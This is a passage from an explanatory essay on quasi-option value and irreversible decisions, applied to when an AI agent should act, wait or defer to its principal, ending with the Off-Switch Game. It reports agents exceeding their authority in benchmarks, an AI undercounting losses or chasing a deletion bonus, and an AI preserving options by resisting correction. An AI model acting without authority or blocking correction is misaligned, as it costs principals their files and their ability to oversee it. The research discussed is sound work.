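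Waiting must also have a limited cost. The buyer of a call option can lose no more than she paid for it, but a company that keeps an archive has no such limit. If the files contain personal data, and a 1 per cent chance of theft during the month would bring a loss of 300, waiting costs another 3 on average. Waiting is then worth 5.1, so the company should delete the files today.

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, doubt that the later decision will be a real one. The holder of a financial option cannot influence the share's value, can see its price in the market and has a contract with an expiry date. A firm developing a new technology may lack all three conditions. What it learns depends on what it tries, and a failed trial never proves that more money or a different market would not have brought success. Executives overseeing many projects can drop one easily, but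 the managers running it have their careers at stake. Managers at one high-technology firm spoke of a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally marked for closure but repeatedly allowed to continue. If a firm does not stop on bad news, a valuation that assumes it will is too high.

Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix deadlines and grounds for abandonment in advance, though a firm that does so may throw away useful discoveries it did not foresee. Critics treated the difficulty as one of implementation. Adner and Levinthal replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that this ignored the sacrifice strict abandonment requires. *Deepening the real options debate*, a later defence of the method, argues that real options can take account of organisational constraints and behavioural biases.

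In the archive example, the danger is that nobody ever returns to the question, so the company keeps the files for ever and gets 0. Waiting is worth 8.1 only if someone makes the later decision. If the probability of that is below about 74 per cent (6 ÷ 8.1), the company does better to delete today. It could instead schedule the deletion for next month, to be cancelled only if someone finds a need for the files. A missed review would then leave the company with an expected 5 instead of 0, and waiting would be worthwhile if the chance of a proper review was above about one in three, as with news that might not arrive. But if nobody carried out the review, the deletion would go ahead even if somebody needed the archive.

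## When expecting to learn does not favour caution

According to Henry's irreversibility effect, someone who expects to learn more should commit less today. This holds in the archive example because the company deletes either everything or nothing. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves it for every irreversible all-or-nothing choice, whatever the decision-maker's attitude to risk. Better information raises only the value of waiting, so a person who would wait for poor information will also wait for good information.

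Epstein calls that result trivial to derive. Many irreversible decisions are about how much to commit, such as how many files to delete or how much carbon dioxide to emit. In these decisions, the prospect of learning can be a reason to commit more.

### Epstein's condition

In Epstein's model, a person chooses a level of commitment *x*, receives a message about an uncertain state of the world, revises her beliefs and then chooses again. He asks how her first choice changes if she expects a more informative message. Following the statistician David Blackwell, he counts one source of messages as more informative than another if everyone who relies on it does at least as well as they would with the other, whatever they have to decide. She does not know in advance which way better information will move her beliefs. Her possible later beliefs are more spread out, but their average is the same.

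Let *J*(*x*, π) be her expected payoff if she commits *x* today, later holds beliefs π, and then makes the best later choice. The marginal value of commitment, *J*ₓ(*x*, π), is her gain from committing slightly more. Epstein's theorem concerns how this marginal value varies with π at the *x* she would choose with the better information.

- If *J*ₓ is concave in π, better information leads her to commit less today, or the same amount.
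- If *J*ₓ is convex in π, better information leads her to commit more, or the same amount.
- If *J*ₓ is neither, the effect can go in either direction, depending on which messages she expects.

A concave function bends downwards, so its average over scattered points is lower than its value at their mean. If the marginal value of commitment is concave in her later beliefs, spreading those beliefs out lowers its average, and she commits less. If it is convex, spreading them out raises the average, and she commits more.

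Suppose the company can delete any share of the archive, with savings and losses in proportion, and let *p* be the probability that somebody needs the files, as the company judges it in a month. Deleting today is worth 10 − 40*p*. Deleting in a month is worth 9 − 40*p*, and the company would do it only if that were positive, which means if *p* were below 0.225. The marginal value of deleting today is the difference:

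10 − 40*p* − max{9 − 40*p*, 0} = min{1, 10 − 40*p*}.

The marginal value stays at 1 until *p* reaches 0.225 and then falls, so it is concave in *p*. Without news, *p* remains 0.1, so the marginal value is 1 and the company deletes everything. With complete news, *p* becomes 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The average marginal value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 30 = −2.1, so the company deletes nothing.

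Epstein's example is a planner who decides how much farmland to pave for highways. She can pave more later but cannot turn a highway back into a farm. The better the information she expects, the less she paves now. The same holds for a producer who can order machines early at a low price or later at a higher one.

In both cases, today's commitment affects the person's later welfare only by limiting what she can do then. The effect can reverse if today's choice also determines how well off she will be. For example, a saver has 100 to spend over three periods. Spending now is an irreversible commitment because she cannot get the money back. Her savings earn nothing between the first and second periods. Whatever she has left after the second period is equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter, and she may find out which before she decides how much to spend in that period.

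Her response depends on her relative risk aversion, which measures how much she dislikes gambles over a given percentage of her consumption. At a value of 1, she is indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of doubling or halving her consumption, and at higher values she refuses. With these numbers, Epstein's model gives the following spending in the first period.

| Relative risk aversion | If she expects no news | If she expects to learn the return |
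|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.1 | 26.2 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 28.9 | 29.7 |

Expecting news makes a person's savings more useful, because she will be able to divide them better. It also means she will be better off later, so she has less need to save. If her risk aversion is above 1, the second effect is larger and she spends more today. The news still benefits her, but expecting it doesn't make her more careful in the meantime.

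Sometimes a person can use new information only if they have already made the commitment. Epstein describes a firm that must order machines before it learns more about the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, expecting better information leads the firm to order fewer machines and adjust its workforce later. If they can't, a firm with few machines will be unable to expand on good news, so expecting to learn leads it to order more machines.

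### Scientific progress and prudence

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, apply Epstein's theorem to the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration's version states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious and irreversible damage. In the paper's model, a substance is useful today but may turn out to be toxic, with harm proportional to the amount that has accumulated. Two economies face the same risk, but only one expects research to reveal how harmful the substance is. The principle has economic support if that economy should consume less now than the other.

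As with the saver, two effects work in opposite directions. Research lets society adjust its later consumption to the true danger, which makes it richer on average and less worried about the future. Gollier and colleagues call this a wealth effect, and it favours consuming more today. But society will also consume a lot after reassuring results and little after alarming ones, so its future is more variable from today's perspective. It prepares for that variability by consuming less today, which they call the "precautionary effect".

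The outcome depends on the utility function *v*, which gives the value of later consumption. Its absolute risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′. Its absolute prudence is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, which measures how strongly a person increases her savings when her future income becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues show that better information reduces consumption today, in general, only if

*P* ≥ 2*A*.

This condition is necessary, and it is also sufficient if the risk is small, if the damage can take only two values, or if *v* belongs to the HARA family, which includes every function with constant relative or constant absolute risk aversion. For any other utility function, they prove that a counterexample exists in which some risk and some improvement in research lead society to consume more of the substance.

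With constant relative risk aversion γ, *v*′ is *c*^(−γ), so *A* is γ/*c* and *P* is (γ + 1)/*c*. The condition becomes γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, or γ ≤ 1. The prospect of research is a reason to consume less of the substance now if γ is below 1, and more if it is above 1. At exactly 1 it makes no difference. The prospect of research therefore supports early restraint only for people willing to accept an even chance of doubling or halving their consumption. Econometric estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, according to Gollier and colleagues, and γ would have to be about 30 to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. The precautionary effect is therefore weak support for a general rule of caution.

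Gollier and colleagues then add irreversibility to the model by assuming that nobody can remove the substance faster than it decays. By itself, this constraint always favours lower initial consumption, because society may later want less of the substance than it can get down to. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, the best initial consumption falls from 10 to 4 as the expected information improves, and to less than 2 when the constraint applies. With γ = 1, only the constraint has an effect, and only once the expected information is good enough. With γ = 2, the effects of the information and the constraint conflict, and the best initial consumption dips slightly and then rises as the expected information improves.

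In *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, and that it holds whenever information is worth more to a person who has kept more flexibility. But they accept that it fails when people are very reluctant to move consumption from one period to another. This agrees with Epstein's example of the saver, because one parameter in his model sets both risk aversion and this reluctance, so a highly risk-averse saver has both.

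Although a company that must delete all of an archive or none of it can ignore these complications, they matter when a principal sets a limit on an irreversible action, such as how much of a budget an AI system may spend this quarter. If she is risk-averse, expecting to know more next quarter does not by itself mean she should set a lower limit.

### When holding back closes options too

The argument for waiting assumes that doing nothing yet keeps every option open. Climate policy is the standard counterexample, because delay adds long-lasting emissions and early action incurs sunk costs.

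Economists have built both irreversibilities into models, and the results do not always favour caution about emissions. Gollier and colleagues report that Kolstad (1996) added a constraint that stops a government reducing its pollution controls once it has built them. If the government learns that damage is low, it is left with equipment it doesn't need, and precautionary cuts are no longer optimal in his model. Ulph and Ulph (1997) found that the irreversibility effect can fail even in what they called a "textbook model of global warming", where the prospect of learning may justify higher emissions today.

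How much each irreversibility matters depends on whether anyone will later want to reverse the step. Gollier and colleagues thought in 2000 that a government was rather unlikely to want emissions below zero. If it never does, being unable to remove gas from the air does not restrict its choices, though the gas may still do great harm. Excess capital in pollution control, however, becomes a burden as soon as the news about warming is good. Delay also does direct harm because, as the OECD handbook notes, warming continues while governments wait for better science.

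*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) examines a case where the irreversible harm comes entirely from failing to act, described there as a "sin of omission". Sewage feeds algae in a lake. The trout eventually recover if the authorities build a treatment plant in time. But if they wait too long, another species may take the trout's place, and the trout may not return even after the water is clean. Building the plant is reversible, because the authorities can later stop using it.

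Their correction for learning is more general than the one in Arrow and Fisher's forest, because it allows for information on both sides:

(value of information if one acts now) − (value of information if one does not).

The prospect of learning strengthens the case for acting if information would be worth more after acting than after waiting, and strengthens the case for holding back if it would be worth less. In the forest example, information is worth nothing after the trees are gone, so only its value after waiting counts.

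Suppose the archive is on old tapes that nobody will be able to read after this week. Doing nothing has the same effect as deletion and is worth 6. The company can instead spend 1.5, which it cannot recover, to copy the tapes and decide about the copy in a month. If it expects to learn by then whether anybody needs the files, copying is worth 8.1 − 1.5 = 6.6, so it should copy the tapes now. If it expects to learn nothing, copying is worth 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, so it should let the tapes go.

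Now suppose the copying firm insists on a permanent storage contract. The company would be unable to act on the news whether it had copied the tapes or lost them. The information would have no value, so the company should choose by an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. An AI system that avoids every irreversible action can therefore do irreversible damage, and instructions to "wait when unsure" need to account for what happens in the meantime.

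### Information that comes only from acting

Waiting also loses its advantage when the information comes from acting, as in drilling for oil. In Freeman's 1984 model, developing even a tiny part of a wilderness reveals everything there is to learn, so preserving all of it is never the best choice.

Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, model a planner who can learn by developing land. She learns more about whether a species will die out by felling many trees than by felling a few. Information may also arrive from outside with some probability, and the chance of learning rises with the share of land she develops. The paper defines the testing value as what she gains from being able to learn by developing, beyond what she would gain from outside information alone.

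If information comes only from outside, a risk-neutral planner in this model either develops all the land or preserves all of it at first. If she can also learn by developing, it is often best to start by developing only part of it. Sometimes this means losing land she would otherwise have preserved, and sometimes it means keeping land she would otherwise have developed at once.

The archive example can show both results. Suppose people who need the files speak up only if they find some missing, and the chance that they speak up within the month equals the share of files the company has deleted. Savings and losses are again proportional to that share. The second row of the table adds a one-half chance that a need comes to light anyway.

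| | Delete everything today | Delete nothing for a month | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside news | 6 | 5 | 6.36, deleting 66% today |
| Half of all needs come to light anyway | 6 | 6.55 | 6.71, deleting 32% today |

With no outside news, the company would have deleted everything, so the trial saves a third of the archive for now. In the second case, it would have waited, so it loses a third of the files by running the trial.

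Both trials destroy files that somebody may need. The company could instead take the whole archive offline for a month without deleting any of it. People who needed the files would notice that they were missing, and the company would restore access. The only loss would be a short interruption and the price of a month's storage. A trial like this provides the information that would come from deleting the files, but it can be undone, so it is worth looking for one before choosing between deletion and delay.

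Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, gives firms that are considering AI a similar set of three choices. A firm can deploy a system now, run a limited pilot or wait. Deployment earns money at once, but its cost is sunk and the installed system may capture only part of later improvements in AI models. A pilot earns nothing directly. It makes the firm better at using AI, for example by teaching it how to prepare data and check outputs, and the firm then decides about deployment after it has seen how far the models have improved. A pilot is at least as good as waiting if its cost *p* satisfies

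*p* ≤ δ × E[increase in the value of the later deployment decision],

where δ discounts the future.

In one of Tewari's illustrations, the quality of AI models starts at 1 and the firm expects it to reach 1.8. If a system installed now would gain a fifth of that improvement, immediate deployment is worth −0.098, waiting is worth 0.014, and a pilot is worth 0.117 after subtracting its cost of 0.12. The pilot would still be better than waiting if it cost up to about 0.22. If the system would gain four fifths of the improvement, immediate deployment is best, at 0.358. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay when a system installed today would be hard to upgrade.

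Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, makes clear that these numbers are invented. The model is also less about caution than its title suggests. The firm in the model knows in advance how much it will learn from the pilot, and it learns a skill, not whether the system is harmful. Tewari does suggest adding uncertain findings to a later version. A company that runs pilots to find out about harm needs a different justification, closer to Attanasi and Montesano's, and a pilot in which the harm would show up.

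### How fast a society should adopt AI

The same question arises for governments that regulate AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which many sectors can adopt a productive but possibly dangerous technology while society learns about the danger. The best path of adoption is gradual and typically convex, meaning slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical growth calls for slower adoption, because a more productive technology does more harm when it goes wrong. Firms that do not bear all of the damage adopt too quickly. Applying the same regulation to every sector reduces this problem but generally does not eliminate it.

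Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that the precautionary motive for delay depends on how regulators learn. If they learn mainly from real-world use of AI, slower adoption also slows learning. Gans finds that this generally favours faster adoption, which reveals harms sooner and lets regulators respond. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it later.

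This disagreement is mostly about facts. Laboratory tests and research can continue to produce evidence about AI systems while adoption is slow, but some evidence, such as how millions of users change their habits, comes only from use. Even then, Gans's argument holds only if harms appear early and on a small scale. If a harm takes ten years to show, or comes as a single disaster, wide adoption exposes more people to it without giving regulators a useful warning. Where early use is informative and its harms are limited, a small and reversible start has much of the benefit of both policies.

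### When waiting is the cautious choice

The prospect of learning favours holding back from an irreversible action under these conditions:

- Useful news will arrive in time to change the decision, whether or not anybody acts now.
- Holding back leaves more of the later choices open than acting does.
- The choice is all-or-nothing, or the marginal value of committing is concave in later beliefs.
- No small or reversible trial would bring the same news at a lower cost.
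- The delay, including the attention of whoever makes the later decision, costs less than the news is worth.

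## From "wait" to "let the human decide": the argument premise by premise

The prospect of learning can justify waiting, but it does not settle who should make the later decision. The full argument for leaving that decision to the principal has five premises:

1. The action is irreversible, and the principal can afford to delay it.
2. Information that bears on the choice will arrive during the delay.
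3. That information will reach the principal in a way that the AI system cannot fully anticipate or receive.
4. The principal will use it well.
5. An AI system with authority to act would not wait, or would not consult her, as she would wish.

Therefore the AI system should advise and the principal should decide.

The first two premises show only that somebody should wait. The rest are claims about the two parties. The fourth premise holds in the archive example by assumption, since the company deletes the files only if nobody needs them. How well people make such choices in practice is an empirical question.

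Whether a delay is worthwhile depends partly on how much of the principal's attention it takes, which the archive example ignores. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available and answers at most one question per period. The model penalizes every period a task stays unfinished, and separately penalizes searching the records, interrupting the person and the time she takes to answer. In the archive example, waiting is worth 2.1 more than deleting today, so the company should delete the archive without the manager's review if the review would use time worth more than 2.1. Wang and colleagues also prove that no policy that considers each task separately is optimal, because every question delays the others. A principal who insists on making every irreversible decision may therefore reach the important ones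 late.

But she cannot save attention by letting the AI act and reviewing the results afterwards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that overriding an agent may be impossible once it has taken an irreversible action. It also acknowledges that oversight can be burdensome enough to defeat the purpose of using an agent.

### Whoever decides later gets the benefit

The main objection to the argument is that quasi-option value (QOV) belongs to whoever makes the later decision. The formula does not depend on who that is, so an AI system that shares the principal's aims and can wait captures all of the QOV.

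Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give the objection a mathematical form. In their model, a human knows the true objective and an AI system does not. At some random later time the human reveals it, and the AI, which does all the acting, pursues it from then on. The question is how the AI should behave in the meantime. If the chance of learning the objective is *p* in every period, its best policy is to maximise

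*R*′(*s*) = (1 − *p*) E[*R*(*s*)] + *p* E[*V*\*(*s*)],

with a heavier discount on the future than usual. Here *s* is the state of the world, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in that state under one possible objective, and *V*\*(*s*) is the most the AI could achieve from there if that objective turned out to be the true one. E averages over the possible objectives.

The second term gives the AI a reason to stay in states from which it could still serve many different objectives. So even without being told to be careful, it avoids an irreversible step unless the immediate reward is large enough. If it never expects to learn more, it maximises the average reward, just as a company that expected no new information would delete the archive today.

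*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) describes a similar aim. The agent would begin ambitious plans but pause before the action that would destroy option value, then seek more information about what people want.

Turner and colleagues also warn that an AI preserving its own ability to pursue many goals may do so by preventing people from correcting it. The principal then no longer has the options that the AI keeps open.

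The value of keeping authority is the principal's expected payoff when she decides after hearing the AI's advice, minus her expected payoff when the AI decides. The archive example shows how much this value depends on who learns what. In the table below, the AI has exactly the company's aims, and amounts are in thousands of euros.

| Who learns within the month whether anyone needs the files | Principal decides | AI decides | Value of keeping authority |
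|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Only the principal, and the AI does not ask | 8.1 | 6 | 2.1 |
| Only the principal, and the AI asks and complies | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Only the AI, and it reports what it learns | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Only the AI, and its report does not reach her in time | 6 | 8.1 | −2.1 |

If both the AI and the principal learn, the AI waits a month and then does what the company would have done. If only the principal learns and the AI does not ask, the AI has no reason to wait, so it deletes the archive today for a payoff of 6. The company loses 2.1 rather than the full QOV of 3.1 because deleting today avoids the month's storage cost. The loss would be 3.1 if a rule forced the AI to wait but gave it no way to consult anyone, since it would then delete the archive a month later without having learned anything.

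The value in the last row is negative, so QOV is a reason to delegate when the AI is the one who will learn and the principal will not hear from it.

If the AI asks the principal for her verdict and follows it, the value of keeping authority with her falls back to zero, even when she has information she can't share. Suppose her lawyer tells her in confidence that a former client is about to sue. She can't explain this to an AI system whose logs other people can read, but she can tell it to keep the files, and an AI that complies does as well as one that knows about the lawsuit. The third premise is therefore weaker than it looks, because private information supports human authority only if the AI fails to ask for her verdict or fails to follow it.

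*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes clarification, in which an agent seeks information but keeps control, from deferral, in which it passes the decision to someone else. With the archive, an AI that asks and then does what she tells it has in effect deferred. It still decides only whether to ask. The case for an advisory AI then depends on whether the AI's judgment about when to ask would be worse than a standing rule that it must always ask.

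### What the principal may learn that the AI does not

The AI cannot observe some facts, such as what was said on a telephone call or at a trade fair, but others leave traces in records it can read. Wang and colleagues calculate how long an agent should keep searching before it asks. Suppose there is an even chance that the answer is in the records, and that each search has a 1/2 chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/6 if the first fails, and the third with probability 1/10 if the first two fail. Each failed search therefore gives the AI a stronger reason to ask its principal.

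It can also learn from what she does. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study an assistant that can't see the state of the world but can see the actions of a human who does. They give algorithms with proven guarantees for learning to cooperate with her. However, the guarantees cover total performance over many rounds, not a choice that can be made only once, such as deleting a company's only copy of an archive.

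Her own wishes may change too. The company might decide next month to commission a history of itself, and the AI can't find that future decision in any log. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates an AI helping a person who is still learning which of several options they like. When the AI took this learning into account, it reduced the person's losses for most of the simulated ways of learning. When it assumed that the person already knew their preferences and only made occasional mistakes, they could end up worse off than with no help. Similarly, an AI that treats its principal's present wishes as final will undervalue waiting to see whether they change.

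Waiting doesn't reveal every future preference, though. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) discusses choices that change the person who makes them, so she may value the outcome differently after living through it. It argues that no AI prediction can remove that uncertainty. But a month of reflection can't remove it either if she can only learn how she will value the outcome by living with the choice. Quasi-option value is then not a reason to let her make the choice herself, though there may be other good reasons.

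The principal may also learn something about the AI system itself. Suppose an audit of the system's past estimates will finish within the month. With probability 0.8 the audit will show that the system reads the logs correctly, and the chance that somebody needs the archive is then only 2 per cent. With probability 0.2 it will show that the system has been misreading them, and the chance is then 42 per cent. The average is still 10 per cent, so deleting today is still worth 6. If the company waits, it deletes the files after a good audit, for an expected 8.2, and keeps them after a bad one. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 8.2 = 6.56, so the company should wait, even though it will learn nothing further about the archive.

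The AI could also read the audit, but if the audit reveals a fault in how the AI weighs evidence, the same fault may affect how it weighs the audit. This gives the principal a reason to decide that doesn't depend on having information the AI lacks. Off-switch models, which are used to study when an AI should let a human shut it down, start from a related uncertainty about whether the AI has the right objective.

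### Would an AI with authority wait?

The objection assumed that the AI has the principal's aims. Suppose instead that it counts the loss from a wrong deletion as *L*, when the company would really lose 30. It knows that in a month it will find out whether anyone needs the files. By its own count, deleting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × *L*, or 9 − 0.1*L*, and waiting is worth 8.1 as before. It deletes at once if

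9 − 0.1*L* > 8.1, which means *L* < 9.

An AI that counts the loss as 8 would gain 0.1 by its own count from deleting now and cost the company 2.1, even if it knew that the truth would come out in a month. QOV doesn't protect the principal here, because the AI compares the month's storage cost with a loss that it undercounts. The same thing happens if the AI counts the full loss but receives a bonus of more than 21 for any deletion, for instance because its operator rates it on how much space it frees.

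If the company keeps authority, the AI recommends deletion and the company can decline. The company knows the news is coming and how bad a wrong deletion would be, so it waits and gets 8.1. Keeping authority is worth 2.1 even though the AI would learn everything the company learns. An AI may also value the files correctly and still be too hasty or too slow, and the best arrangement depends on which of these it is.

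An unbiased AI can also act too soon. Even if its aims exactly match the company's, it will delete the archive today if it thinks the chance that the principal would learn of a need within the month is below about one in three. If the real chance is higher, the AI is wrong about what she would learn, not about the archive, and she can correct it by telling it when to expect news.

An agent's rule for deciding whether to ask can produce the same error. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only if the expected improvement from hearing the user's answer, compared with acting now, exceeds a penalty for asking. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best. Suppose the AI applies this rule to the archive today. The manager doesn't yet know whether anyone needs the files, so her answer wouldn't improve the decision, and the AI deletes them. To avoid this, the AI has to treat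 "wait a month and then ask" as one of its options.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds another way for an agent to learn, which is to act, let the user correct it and act again. This can take less effort than asking a question when the mistake is easy to undo, such as moving a file to the wrong folder. The paper limits the method to settings in which the user can still respond with a correction. After a permanent deletion, the user can still object, but the AI can't undo it.

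*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten current models on short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The models could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In matched pairs of scenarios, making the action irreversible reduced how often each model chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points. The models evidently take irreversibility into account, although a review found that about half of the pairs on reversibility and stakes also differed in some other way.

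Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. The second test also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Still, a principal who asks an AI system whether it would consult her before deleting something shouldn't rely much on the answer.

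AuthorizationBench, another benchmark that Pochampally describes, has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents acted without authorisation in 10.5 to 26.6 per cent of runs. If an AI deleted the archive without asking that often, and otherwise waited and asked, keeping authority would be worth between about 0.2 and 0.6. That is much less than 2.1, and a busy manager might reasonably decide that it isn't worth her time. She would decide differently for an archive with a thousand times as much at stake. The tasks are based on situations where agents had already gone wrong, so these rates may be too high for ordinary work.

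When Pochampally wrote the rule out, the failures almost disappeared. Three of the models applied explicit policies about when to act and when to ask with a balanced accuracy of 97.3 to 100 per cent (the average of their accuracy on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask). A company could therefore instruct its AI to wait a month and ask before permanently deleting any archive. The company would keep authority over those deletions and delegate the rest of the work, which may be all it needs.

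### Does maximising expected value undervalue waiting?

In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) describes a class of computer tasks that people should lead and AI should support, and lists irreversible consequences among their characteristics. Li claims that systems that maximise expected value will "systematically underweight" QOV because they treat a decision as a one-shot calculation, and that they therefore commit too early. This claim would support the fifth premise for nearly every AI system, whatever its aims.

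This is true of a system that compares deleting the archive now only with keeping it for ever, as a conventional cost-benefit analysis does. But the 8.1 for waiting is also an expected value, so a system that considers waiting will choose it. Li also cites Dixit and Pindyck's high threshold for irreversible investment as if it conflicted with maximising expected utility, but investors in the models behind that threshold maximise expected value over plans that include acting later.

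Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, study planning problems in which information improves while opportunities expire. They call these maturing Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a series of choices whose results depend on the current state and the action taken. For actions that will still be available later, Liu and colleagues compare three values:

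- *J*(now), the value of choosing the best action and taking it now
- *J*(delay), the value of choosing now but acting later
- *J*(adapt), the value of choosing and acting later, after the news

The information gain is *J*(adapt) − *J*(delay). The delay cost is an upper limit on what the decision-maker loses by postponing any one of these actions. If the delay cost is no larger than the information gain, she can postpone them all and consider only the opportunities about to expire. With the archive's numbers, the three values are 6, 5 and 8.1, so the information gain is 3.1, which is the QOV, and the delay cost is 1. Liu and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process can already represent all of this. Their contribution is to organise the choice around what must happen now and what can wait.

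Their experiments give Li more support. In one, a business orders stock from a cheap supplier, which stops taking orders before a better demand forecast arrives, and from a more expensive supplier, which still takes orders afterwards at the same price. Ordering early from the expensive supplier therefore has no advantage. Liu and colleagues trained one learning system that could still order early from that supplier and another that had to wait for the forecast before doing so. Both had the same information, training method and training budget. The restricted system earned 132.5 more on average in tests (95 per cent confidence interval 56.6 to 213.0), and 214.6 more when the business reviewed its orders daily.

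The unrestricted system could have done everything the restricted one did, but it had not fully learned to wait by the end of its training. So a system trained to maximise expected value may undervalue waiting, even though maximising expected value does not do so in principle.

A fixed rule to wait can also make results worse. In another version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues added a surcharge on late orders from the expensive supplier. When the surcharge was small, a system that always deferred those orders still did better after training than the unrestricted one, even though the rule excluded some of the best early orders. As the surcharge rose, the deferring system came to do worse. No human made the later choice in any of these experiments. If the problem is that an AI commits too early, it may be enough to build the option of waiting into its planning.

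### Other reasons for human control

People who want a human to decide often have other reasons, which they may loosely call preserving option value. These can be good reasons, but they apply under different conditions.

Risk aversion is a reason for caution, but not for leaving the decision to a human, because the company could give the AI the same aversion to loss. Suppose a loss of 30 would nearly bankrupt the company, so it weighs that loss as heavily as a risk-neutral company would weigh a loss of 90. Deleting the archive today is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, no better than keeping the files for ever, even if no new information will ever arrive.

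Accountability does require a person. Li's example is a routine tax return, which takes no difficult judgement to prepare but which someone has to sign under penalty of perjury. Li also cites *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult algorithmic risk scores at sentencing but required them to exercise independent judgement. If the law made a named officer answerable for destroying records, the company would need that officer's decision even if the AI learned everything she learned. The requirement would apply to reversible actions too, so it doesn't depend on irreversibility. Li argues that the accountable person should make the decision herself, with the AI in support, because someone who only reviews and signs a finished recommendation tends to accept it.

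Sometimes the parties have the facts and disagree about what matters. In Li's example, a humanitarian organisation must divide medical supplies between three refugee camps. An algorithm recommends sending the least to a camp that houses a persecuted minority, because more people are infected elsewhere. Better infection data would improve the algorithm's estimate but would not settle how much weight impartiality should have. Delaying to consult the camps is valuable because it may produce agreement and gives the decision legitimacy. QOV does not measure that value unless the consultation also reveals facts that could change the choice.

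People also value deciding for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated this experimentally from the better results that control may bring. Participants first set the minimum terms on which they would let somebody else decide. Those terms implied two gambles, one from keeping the decision and one from giving it up. When participants later valued the same gambles with no decision attached, most valued the gamble from giving up the decision more highly, so they had demanded extra compensation for losing control.

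If a principal would pay 0.5 to make the choice about the archive herself, keeping authority is worth 0.5 to her even if the AI would make the same choice. That is a real benefit when she bears the consequences. In a company, however, the manager enjoys control at the owners' expense, so her reluctance to delegate is weak evidence that delegation would be a mistake.

Formal authority may not protect her range of choices either. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) simulates an AI that recommends the option it expects a person to value most. The AI's influence also makes that option more valuable. The person still makes every choice, but the other options lose value over time and she increasingly chooses the same one. An advisory AI could narrow a company's options in this way even if it never deleted a file.

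## Should a better-informed AI defer? The off-switch models

An AI system that asks its principal for a verdict and follows it does as well as one that knows everything she knows. Researchers have used off-switch models to study whether an AI would choose to ask. These are small games in which an AI can either let a person stop it or go ahead regardless. In the simplest of them, an AI that shares the person's aims has a reason to defer to her, but that reason weakens as the AI learns more.

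### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI system that is about to act for a human. The AI moves first. It can act at once, so that she cannot stop it; switch itself off; or tell her its plan and wait, after which she either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action is worth *U* to her, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The AI aims to do what is best for her but is unsure of *U*, which she knows.

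Without her, the AI can get E[*U*] by acting or 0 by stopping, so its best result is max(E[*U*], 0). If it waits, a rational human lets it proceed only when *U* is positive, and the expected payoff is E[max(*U*, 0)]. The gain from deferring is therefore

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. If acting looks good on average, the gain equals the expected loss she prevents.

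All of this holds only if her decision depends on *U*. Suppose she let the action through with a fixed probability *p*, whatever the action was worth. Waiting would then be worth *p* × E[*U*], which is never more than the AI could get by choosing for itself.

Like quasi-option value (QOV), the formula subtracts a maximum of averages from an average of maximums. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never has negative value. But nothing in their game depends on time. The human already knows *U*, so the AI gains by asking her today, even about an action it could easily undo.

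The off-switch argument is a reason to consult a person who knows something, whereas QOV is a reason to wait until more is known. In the archive example, if the manager already knew whether anyone needed the files, asking her today would raise the expected payoff from 6 to 9. But she won't know for a month, so asking her today gains nothing.

### Why a better-informed AI gains less

Suppose the AI's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with a positive mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The gain from deferring is then

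σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ),

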